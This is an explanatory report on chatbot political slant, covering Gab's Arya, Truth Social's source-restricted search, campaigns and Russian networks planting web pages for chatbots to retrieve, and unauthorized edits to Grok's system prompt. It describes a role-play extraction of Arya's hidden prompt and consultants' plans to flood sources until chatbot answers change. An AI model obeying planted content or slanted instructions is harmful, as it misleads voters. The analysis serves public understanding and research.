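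About a year later, on 23 January 2024, Gab unveiled 81 chatbot characters, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*. They included Galileo, Charles Darwin and Adolf Hitler, and political types such as a "far-right wing nationalist" and a follower of the white supremacist streamer Nick Fuentes. The Fuentes follower encouraged Holocaust denial and blamed left-wingers for the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Hitler character came with suggested questions, including one about how he had improved life for German families. Arya was Gab's general-purpose assistant, the counterpart to ChatGPT.

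Arya's system prompt soon became public because Arya printed it for users. A user of the discussion site Lemmy, mozz, asked Arya to play an AI researcher trying to extract the prompt, and also to provide the prompt. The text began by describing Arya as a "noble assistant" that was "helpful, uncensored, unbiased". Other users got much the same wording, which makes it less likely that Arya invented the text, as chatbots sometimes do when people ask for their instructions.

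The version of the prompt that circulated in 2024 also listed Arya's beliefs, several of which are false. One was that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, but German records and population data show that Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Others were that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. Human activity is warming the planet, and recounts and court cases found no fraud that could have changed the election result. The prompt also endorsed the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about a plot to replace white populations. Other beliefs on the list, such as that white privilege doesn't exist, are part of ordinary political argument. The instruction to oppose vaccines is not a factual claim, but the usual reason for opposing them, that they do more harm than good, is false. A company could easily have written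 a conservative prompt without the false claims.

Torba markets Arya on its politics and its religion. In July 2025, after Musk's Grok posted praise of Hitler, he emailed Gab's users to say that no AI model except Arya reliably landed in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass. He wrote that Grok's posts had resulted from a temporary bug, while at Gab the same lack of restraint was "a foundational feature". *Gab AI*, by FCAS, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reproduces the email. On his podcast, in *Shaping the AI Narrative*, Torba asks Christians to imagine an AI that reflects their values and presents it as resistance to a Silicon Valley monopoly.

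### Two tests with opposite results

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, checked Torba's claim about the Political Compass in 2025. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, they tested five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) and two conservative ones, Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They used the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, a shorter questionnaire that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

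The researchers asked each question in a new chat window, told the chatbot to choose the answer closest to its preferences, and repeated the instruction up to five times if it refused. They collected three answers per question and entered the most common one in the questionnaire, or the median if all three differed. They used the paid version of Arya.

Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass, and the Pew quiz placed it in the "faith and flag" group, the furthest right. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the other chatbots refused or gave both parties a 50.

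But Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the 80 questions, or 34 of them, and sometimes it gave three different answers to the same question. It also garbled the options, turning "strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly", for example. A rough calculation shows what this means for a single answer. Suppose Arya gives its usual answer to any question with probability p and one particular alternative otherwise. Then

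probability that three answers agree = p³ + (1 − p)³.

Brookings got three matching answers to 57.5% of the questions. If Arya gives its usual answer with the same probability each time, independently of its other answers, that probability is about 83%, and a user who asks once gets a different answer about one time in six. The questionnaire scores use the most frequent of three answers, which cuts that to about one in thirteen and makes Arya look steadier than it is in use. Brookings acknowledges that its method hides inconsistency. The other 42.5% of questions include changes from "agree" to "strongly agree" as well as changes from "agree" to "disagree", and only the second kind would show that Arya has no settled position.

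In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, by contrast, half of Arya's answers were exclusively left-leaning and hardly any were exclusively right-leaning. Both results could be correct, because the two tests differed in several ways.

The most important difference may be how the testers reached Arya. Brookings used the same product as Gab's customers, while the Post used the API with its own system prompt, which had no political content. If Arya's conservatism comes mainly from Gab's system prompt, and the Post's prompt replaced it, the Post tested the underlying model without the instructions that make it conservative. This explanation fails if Gab adds its own instructions to every request. Schaul reports that Gab did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

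The form of the questions probably mattered too. Brookings asked Arya for its own preferences, and a prompt that lists a chatbot's beliefs is clearly relevant to that kind of question. The Post asked about policies, such as whether to keep the electoral college, and allowed only short answers. A model can answer such questions with the arguments most common in its training.

Instructions can change a chatbot's answers only superficially, as an interview published around the start of 2024 shows. In *Deplatformed*, Covucci interviewed Gab's GigaChad, a hypermasculine character that praised Donald Trump and warned against seed oils. When Covucci asked which world events worried it, GigaChad listed climate change and the spread of misinformation, much as ChatGPT might have. When Covucci said this was out of character, it dismissed both as concerns for "beta cucks and libtards". This is one chat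 with a character other than Arya, but it is what one would expect from a mainstream model given a right-wing prompt. Such a model would stay in role when the conversation calls attention to the role and slip out of it at other times.

Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests, which were months apart. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in July, suggests that any such change did not make Arya moderate. The researchers tested ten chatbots with conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, in which a simulated user moved from first contact with extremist ideas towards action. They classed 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, compared with about one in thirty for the mainstream systems. Across the chatbots, the most common harm in the riskier responses was validating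 a conspiracy theory. These ratings don't measure whether a chatbot leans left or right, since a model could favour higher taxes and still endorse a conspiracy theory about Jews. The prompts also introduced extremist themes, while the Post's questions were neutral in tone.

Nobody outside Gab seems to know which model Arya runs on or whether Gab has retrained it. Brookings attributes Arya's conservative scores to fine-tuning, but a system prompt could produce the same scores. FCAS says there is no public information about Arya's training, but also says Gab trained its early characters on posts from its own site. Asking the same questions through the app and the API on the same day would show how much of the disagreement comes from how testers reached Arya. Until someone does this, the Post's result is weak evidence about what Gab's customers see, and the Brookings result is good evidence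 only about how Arya describes its own politics.

### Why a company might sell slant

Torba has political convictions, but a company without any could still profit from a slanted chatbot. The standard economic model of why newspapers can profit from slanted coverage comes from Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), and it applies to chatbots with little change.

Place political opinions on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Let d be the position that the evidence supports, b what a user already believes, and n the answer the user gets. The user dislikes slant but also dislikes contradiction, so the total cost of using the product is

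χ(n − d)² + φ(n − b)² + P,

where P is the price, χ measures how much the user minds slant, and φ how much the user minds being contradicted. Take χ = φ = 1 and d = 0. For a user with b = 1, the accurate answer n = 0 costs 0 + 1 = 1, apart from the price. An answer of n = 0.5 costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This user is therefore happier with an answer halfway between the evidence and the belief.

Now suppose a seller designs its answers for a user with belief B, so that its answer is B/2. For a user with belief b, the cost becomes

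½(B − b)² + ½b² + P.

The middle term is the same for every seller, so users choose by price and by how far the seller's target B is from their own belief.

Let two sellers compete for users spread evenly between −1 and +1, each of whom will buy from one of them. The sellers first choose their targets, then their prices, and have no costs. With targets at −B and +B, the user who is indifferent between the two has the belief b = (P₂ − P₁)/2B. The left-hand seller gets everyone to the left of that point and earns

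P₁ × ½[1 + (P₂ − P₁)/2B].

Each seller sets the price that maximises its own profit given the other's price, so both charge 2B. The table shows the results for several pairs of targets.

| Targets (left, right) | Prices | Shares of users | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | 0, 0 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 50%, 50% | 1.5, 1.5 |
| −1.5, 0.5 | 1.67, 2.33 | 42%, 58% | 0.69, 1.36 |

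Two sellers in the middle offer the same thing, so they undercut each other until neither makes any money. Moving apart gives each seller customers who would be unhappy with the other, and lets both charge more. In the last row, the right-hand seller has moved back towards the centre. It wins 58% of the users, but both sellers cut their prices and its profit falls from 1.5 to 1.36. A seller more than 1.5 from the centre gains by moving inwards, so the two settle at −1.5 and +1.5.

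At those targets, the sellers' answers are −0.75 and +0.75. Competition has made both products more extreme than any of their customers want, since even the most right-wing user, at b = 1, would like an answer of 0.5 best.

The sellers choose different slants only under certain conditions. If users care only about accuracy (φ = 0), everyone wants n = d and no one will buy slant. If all users share one belief, both sellers slant towards it and compete on price. If the product is free and each seller wants as many users as possible, perhaps to show them advertisements, both do best by taking a position in the middle. This last case matters for chatbots because most people use free versions. Gab offers Arya in free and paid versions, and the argument for choosing different slants applies mainly to the paid one.

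The model also assumes that the products are equally good. Suppose instead that both are free, a mainstream chatbot targets 0, a conservative rival targets 1, and the mainstream one is better at everyday tasks by an amount Q, in the same units as the costs above. A user then prefers the rival only if b > 0.5 + Q. The rival attracts a quarter of all users at Q = 0, an eighth at Q = 0.25, and none at Q = 0.5. A small company competing with OpenAI and Google has to expect a large Q. If the mainstream chatbot leans left, the rival attracts more users. With the mainstream target at −0.5 and equal quality, its share rises from 25% to 37.5%. By the same arithmetic, a mainstream company that moves its model towards the centre takes customers away from Gab.

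### Evidence from newspapers

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested the demand argument in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), a study of more than 400 American daily newspapers. They searched the 2005 records of Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as the Republicans' "death tax" for what Democrats called the estate tax. They then counted those phrases in each newspaper to measure which party's language it shared. Rozado's vocabulary test for chatbots works in a similar way.

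Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether readers wanted slant by comparing newspaper circulation across zip codes, using political donations to estimate each zip code's politics. Newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in more Republican zip codes, even within the same city. From this, the researchers estimated the most profitable slant for each newspaper, and the actual slant was close to it on average. Readers' politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained far less, and newspapers in the same chain were not noticeably alike in slant once the researchers accounted for location.

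This is good evidence that a business will follow its customers' politics even if its owner doesn't care about politics. It is weaker evidence for the market splitting that Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts. Most American cities had one main daily newspaper, which had to suit the typical local reader, while Gab can look for conservative customers across the country and ignore everyone else. A chatbot can also write a different answer for each user, while a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers.

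### Advice that adjusts to the user

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a chatbot that does adjust its advice to the user. The chatbot has more information than the user about a fact that matters to the user's decision, such as whether a tax cut would raise the user's income. Its objective is both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well off. The second goal favours tilting its advice towards what the user would like to be true.

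The effect depends on whether the user recognizes the slant. A sophisticated user corrects for it, much as a reader discounts a newspaper with a known allegiance. That user still learns less than from an honest adviser, because the AI's advice also responds less to the facts, and discounting can't recover what it leaves out. A naive user mistakes the flattery for information. Political wishes then change factual beliefs, and the beliefs of users with different wishes diverge.

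Two of their results are less intuitive. Better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who most need help get the worst advice. The distortion also matters most when a user's wishes and beliefs differ, whereas in the usual picture of an echo chamber they coincide. A person who wants the tax cut to work but suspects it won't is more exposed than a convinced supporter. On this account, Arya's most committed customers may be harmed least by its slant, at least on subjects where they already believe what they want to be true.

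The model fits a personalised mainstream chatbot better than it fits Arya, whose slant is fixed in advance and advertised. But it also implies that if ChatGPT learns to give conservatives agreeable answers, they will have less reason to pay Gab for a conservative chatbot. The Algorithms+Elections Project found a small shift towards users' own parties when ChatGPT's memory was on.

### Do users want a chatbot that agrees with them?

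All of this assumes that people like having their politics confirmed. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest test of that assumption for chatbots, a survey by the Dartmouth and Stanford political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

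Republicans' complaints may be less of an opening for Gab than they first appear. When the researchers instructed models to answer neutrally, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model that had written them. Hall reports in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones, and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best.

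In the newspaper model, the first half of that finding means that φ is above zero, and the second half suggests that it is small compared with χ for most people. Another possible reading is that neutral answers usually set out both sides' arguments, so conservatives still find their own case in them. The model treats neutrality as a point on a line between two opinions, but a neutral answer that covers both may confirm more people's views than the model allows. Either way, a mainstream company that wants the most users should aim for balanced answers, like those Google's Gemini gave in the Post test.

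The survey is less informative about a niche product, because an average over 10,000 people can conceal a minority who would pay for a chatbot that agrees with them, and Gab needs only a minority. The participants were also judging answers to questions the researchers had chosen, and Hall suspects that people behave differently when they return to a chatbot every day. He distinguishes people's considered wish for neutral answers from what they enjoy in the moment, and cites research in which users preferred personalised chatbots that shared their politics, even though these left them less well informed.

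Data from preference training also show that people like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined which of two answers human raters had chosen in a training set from Anthropic, and found that whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of the choice. The raters were comparing answers mostly on subjects other than party politics, and nobody asked them which chatbot they would subscribe to, so the finding doesn't show that people would give up a more capable chatbot for one that agrees with them.

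Hall has also considered companies offering several models with different politics. He told Harrison that this would give people a choice and prevent any single company from dictating values to everyone, but he also asked whether it is good for people to pick an AI that tells them only what they already believe. He has since built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then lets the user choose a political viewpoint from a menu. If the large companies adopted something like it, conservatives could get a conservative answer from the same product they use for work, and Gab would lose its main selling point.

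Figures on how many people use Arya, or pay for it, do not seem to be public. The nearest substitute is the traffic of Gab AI's account on X. Gab invited people to tag the account from 12 July 2025, and within a few weeks they had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts, according to FCAS. The account replied about 56,000 times. People tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts, though over a longer period that began in March. Tags are also a poor measure of demand for a conservative assistant, because tagging is free and some people do it to provoke or mock the chatbot. About a quarter of the account's posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, which suggests that many users came for that one subject.

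Torba has said that Arya became more popular after Grok's outburst. The Antisemitism Research Center, part of the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement, calls this claim self-serving but possibly partly true, and still describes Gab AI as a fringe tool. A small company can make money from a fringe tool, so low usage would not prove that people won't pay for a slanted chatbot, though it would count against Rozado's expectation that large numbers of people will choose chatbots that match their views. Torba may also not be judging Arya by sales alone. He has written that most people believe whatever an AI model tells them, which would be a reason to keep a slanted chatbot running even if it lost money.

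## Truth Search and planted pages: slant through the sources a chatbot reads

Gab writes political beliefs into its chatbot's instructions. Truth Social, the social media site owned by Donald Trump's media company, seems to have limited the sources its chatbot uses without changing the model. Its search tool, Truth Search, cites a handful of conservative outlets, but it scored left of centre on political questionnaires. Campaigns, anonymous website owners and foreign governments can't change a chatbot's settings, but they can publish pages for it to find.

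### From question to cited answer

Retrieval usually takes four steps. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, so "Is Smith any good on housing?" might become "Jane Smith housing policy state senate". A search engine finds pages and ranks them. The system gives the model the question and excerpts from the top few pages. The model then writes an answer and links to some of the pages.

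Many systems rank pages by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If q is the list for the question and d the list for a page, a common score is

s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Whoever runs the system decides which pages to score. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) describes a retriever that discards every text outside a chosen ideology before it searches. Limiting the search to a short list of sources changes the politics of the pages and also makes them less relevant. Suppose someone asks about public funding for broadcasters and the system passes the three highest-scoring pages to the model. The five best pages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.41 and 0.33 for relevance, but only the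 last three come from approved outlets. The filter therefore replaces the top two pages with two that barely discuss the subject.

Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval does not change the model's weights. If the retrieved excerpts contain little about the question, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, including any slant.

Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that selectively exposing models to articles from left-leaning or right-leaning outlets significantly changes their output on topics such as immigration and crime reduction.

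A balanced set of sources does not guarantee a balanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same events and asked 1,907 questions about them. Of about 71,400 short factual statements drawn from the articles, they labelled some 5,200 as biased, meaning that the statement may be true but its selection or emphasis could sway a reader. When the models had all three articles, they repeated the biased facts of some political sides more than those of others. Newer and larger models did no better, but the side that gained most changed between generations. Four methods for reducing bias worked largely by shortening the answers. The labels are open to dispute, since the five people who judged a sample agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

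A model's lean can also affect which of the available pages it cites. According to *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, language models cite left-leaning outlets more often than conventional search methods do. In controlled experiments, this preference came from the outlet's identity rather than from left-leaning content. Models may therefore cite a partisan site more often if it calls itself a local newspaper.

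### Truth Search

Trump Media (2025) announced a public test of Truth Search on 6 August, promising "contextually accurate answers". The technology comes from Perplexity, whose own product answers questions from web pages. Devin Nunes, then Trump Media's chief executive, said the tool would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. Trump Media needed customers. It lost more than $700 million in 2025 on revenue of $3.7 million, CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) reports.

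For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), Axios reporters put seven questions to both Truth Search and the public version of Perplexity at about the same time. Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven Truth Search answers, including the one about whether the new "Naked Gun" film was good. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version's sources included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, and the two tools had no source in common. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta reports much the same list of Truth Search sources after a few hours of testing, plus a single link to Time.

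Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social is one of many customers building on its API, and that any limit on sources would be Truth Social's choice. The API lets customers choose sources. Trump Media mentioned no restriction in its announcement and did not respond to Axios. Nobody has published the settings, but chance is unlikely to explain why seven matched questions produced no shared sources.

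Axios found the answers themselves generally similar on the two services. Brookings gave Truth Search the same two questionnaires as Arya. Truth Search came out left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass, and its answers to the Pew quiz placed it in the "outsider left" group. Brookings saw little sign that anyone had fine-tuned the model to be conservative.

The sources had little chance to influence Truth Search's answers to the questionnaires. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited only one article about public broadcasting. Its other sources covered education, Trump at the United Nations, the congressional committee on the January 6 attack and the Chinese Communist Party. A retriever with too few outlets to choose from would produce this kind of mismatch. The off-topic articles gave the model no argument about broadcasting to adopt,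 so its answer probably came from training.

Axios' questions were a weak test for a different reason. The answer to whether Trump lost the 2020 election is well established, so a model would have learned it in training and could give it whatever outlet it cited. The choice of sources should matter more for recent events, which were not in the model's training data. In May 2026, nine months after launch, CJR asked Truth Search for the latest news on the war with Iran, and all ten sources it cited were Fox News. The tool still relied on a very narrow range of sources, and it kept crashing.

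Trump Media's Truth Search did not have conservative opinions when Brookings tested it. But if the company wanted to send users to friendly outlets, the tool works, because anyone who clicks on a source is likely to land on Fox News.

### What outsiders can and cannot do

Trump Media can keep every unwanted page away from the model, whatever the question. An outsider can only add pages and hope that they rank well enough for the system to pick them. Getting a page picked is easiest when few others cover the subject, as with a candidate for a state legislature, and hardest when newspapers cover it heavily. But one planted page can reach the chatbots of several competing companies.

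Restricted source lists and planted pages also leave different traces. A chatbot with a restricted list draws on the same few outlets for every subject, including films. A planted page affects only answers about its own subject, but it may affect several chatbots at once. Both kinds of slant are deliberate, but whoever plants a page does not work for the chatbot's maker. The maker may not know about the page, and can remove it after finding out.

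### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political campaigns now openly write web content to influence chatbots' answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature. When asked about the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd had the same focus, but chatbots had found only basic information about him. After he added questions and answers about himself to his website, the chatbot's answer shifted in his favour.

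Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June 2026. It checks what chatbots say about a candidate and suggests changes to the candidate's website, Wikipedia and Ballotpedia entries, and posts on Reddit. Chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the website made the difference. But material added to a source can clearly reach a chatbot's answers. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots for political clients, added material to Wikipedia and saw it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later.

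Experts disagree about how much campaigns can control what chatbots say. Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor, told The New York Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Haines has a tool to promote, and his best examples are likely to come from small races where a candidate's website is one of the few sources.

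Some consultants offer to do much more than improve a candidate's website. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch from the Texas firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent suggested creating hundreds of policy pages and citations, buying placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit and YouTube. It would then question the chatbots repeatedly and keep changing the material until their answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the pitch is not evidence that he bought the service. Consultants charge from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for advice and paid media.

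A candidate's own website is ordinary publicity as long as the chatbot makes clear whose site it is. If a campaign places material on other sites, voters may not be able to tell that the campaign is behind it.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some sites hide their purpose by imitating local newspapers. For the NPR report *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The chatbot put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

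It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified them as part of a group of 37. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. ChatGPT cited the ten sites in 19 answers, about half the answers in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, as Huo notes, so a company can keep such pages out by the way it handles search results.

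NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had run a broader audit in September 2026. Its analysts picked 12 partisan sites posing as local news, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results, which cover 168 answers, an average of 24 per chatbot.

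| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

With so few questions, only the large gaps mean much. Copilot and Claude, for example, differ by one answer. The overall figure also can't be applied to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had material on.

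Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, only one mentioned that the site was partisan. In 7.7% of all the answers, the text named only partisan sites, though the list at the end included other links. Voters would have had trouble telling the sites' politics from their names. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media ran The Alaska Independent, while the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran The Alaska Navigator, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

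The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning sites published far more often, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect the models' politics. An outsider may be able to tilt chatbots by producing more pages than the other side. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

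### Russian propaganda and the Pravda network

Foreign governments have used similar sites for longer. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites posing as local news. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, had set up the sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers.

The following March, NewsGuard reported on a larger Moscow-based network called Pravda, Russian for "truth". According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believes the network floods the web with false claims mainly to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. TIME reported that NewsGuard also found chatbots became more likely to share false information about topics in the news as they gained the ability to search the web. Propagandists could then reach chatbots through search, without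 waiting for the next round of training.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, had a more reassuring result. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

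The six chatbots challenged false stories about three-quarters of the time, more often than ordinary search results did. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers still contained useful context.

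### Why the two audits differ

The audits' findings differ partly because they measured different things. NewsGuard's September audit counted an answer as bad if it cited a partisan site, even if everything in the answer was true. NPR checked whether the answer was right, so a chatbot could cite Russian state media and still pass if it explained that the story was false. The AI tools in NPR's test cited state-linked sites at rates broadly similar to those in ordinary search results.

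The material also differed in whether a fact-check could expose it. Other reports can contradict a false story about who bombed a monastery. A page about McCann's plans for affordability may be entirely accurate but slanted because it leaves out his opponent, so a chatbot that checks its facts will find nothing wrong. A user who asks "Did this happen?" is also prompting the chatbot to check, while a user who asks which candidates care about prices gives it no reason to doubt what it reads.

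Finally, the chatbots had better sources available on the foreign stories. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, and some were months old. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Data voids are common in local races because few real newspapers cover those races.

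Chatbots can repeat a false claim about a major race within a day of its appearance. On 20 October 2026 a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation, so users could have caught the error by checking the links.

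Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at chatbots. More than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day, which would have been reason enough to make it. A propagandist who publishes for human readers can reach chatbot users without trying, so a chatbot's false answer is poor evidence that anyone targeted it. Visigent's pitch is much better evidence of intent, because the firm wrote down which answers it wanted and how it planned to get them.

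## Grok: an owner who corrects his chatbot's politics

A chatbot's owner can change its instructions directly, rather than planting web pages and hoping the chatbot finds them. Elon Musk has publicly promised to fix Grok when it gives an answer he dislikes. Musk founded xAI, the company behind Grok, in 2023, and released the chatbot that November. Grok has its own app and also runs inside X, Musk's social network, where users tag @grok under a post to ask whether something is true and it replies publicly.

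Musk presents Grok as a remedy for chatbots he considers too left-wing. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes him calling the "woke mind virus" in AI an "existential danger". Yet Grok seems to have inherited much the same lean as its rivals. *Grok Grok*, a LessWrong post about the version released in February 2025, calls it "rather woke and extremely anti-Trump and anti-Musk".

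### What xAI told its human trainers

xAI tried to change the model itself as well as its instructions. In February 2025 Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described internal training documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI calls the people who rate Grok's answers "tutors", and their ratings help decide which answers the model learns to prefer. The company told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also gave them ten principles, including "be unbiased", "do not moralize, preach, or judge" and not impersonating Musk unless a user asks.

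A neutral chatbot could follow all ten. The worked examples show more clearly how xAI wanted tutors to apply them. In one, Grok lists what the US government is doing about the border crisis, and xAI marks the answer as a violation because it leaves out the government's critics. In another, a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok says yes, then adds that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI marks this as a violation too, because the addition weakens what should have been "a hard yes". xAI wanted a second viewpoint in the first answer but objected to one in the second, and both corrections favoured the conservative side. Not every example favoured that side. The "one-drop rule" classed anyone with any African ancestry as black, and xAI praised an answer that called the rule antiquated and simplistic.

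In late 2024 xAI also started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors challenged Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, and trained it not to bring up terms like LGBTQ+ unprompted. They also taught it to be more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one called the product "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another thought the work was "very normal" for the industry. The documents are better evidence than these impressions because they record which answers the company wanted, though they don't show how much the ratings changed the model.

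### Two instructions that xAI disowned

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw in its reasoning that its system prompt included the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this in posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He also wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point".

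The instruction and its removal are therefore certain, but we have only Babuschkin's word for who wrote it and why. The slant was deliberate, because someone chose whom to protect and acted on it, but we don't know whether the company made that choice. Even if Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change Grok's answers for everyone without a second person checking.

It happened again three months later, on 14 May. For several hours, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects such as a baseball pitcher's salary and cuts to Medicaid with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on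 a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not name the person in its statement or quote the wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a supposed text that Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but warns that chatbots invent such things. Suspicion fell on Musk, who comes from South Africa and often posts similar claims. That gives him a motive, but it is not evidence that he or anyone acting for him made the change. In the same week Grok also declared itself "skeptical" that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and no published prompt explains that answer.

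### Why a system prompt is fast, cheap and blunt

A model receives its system prompt as ordinary text, placed before the user's message. If s is the system prompt, x the message and w the model's weights, the probability of an answer y is

p(y | s, x; w).

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, w, which takes examples, computing and testing. Editing the system prompt, s, leaves the weights alone and can affect the next answer. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, makes this point in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The edit costs almost nothing and is as quick to undo as to make.

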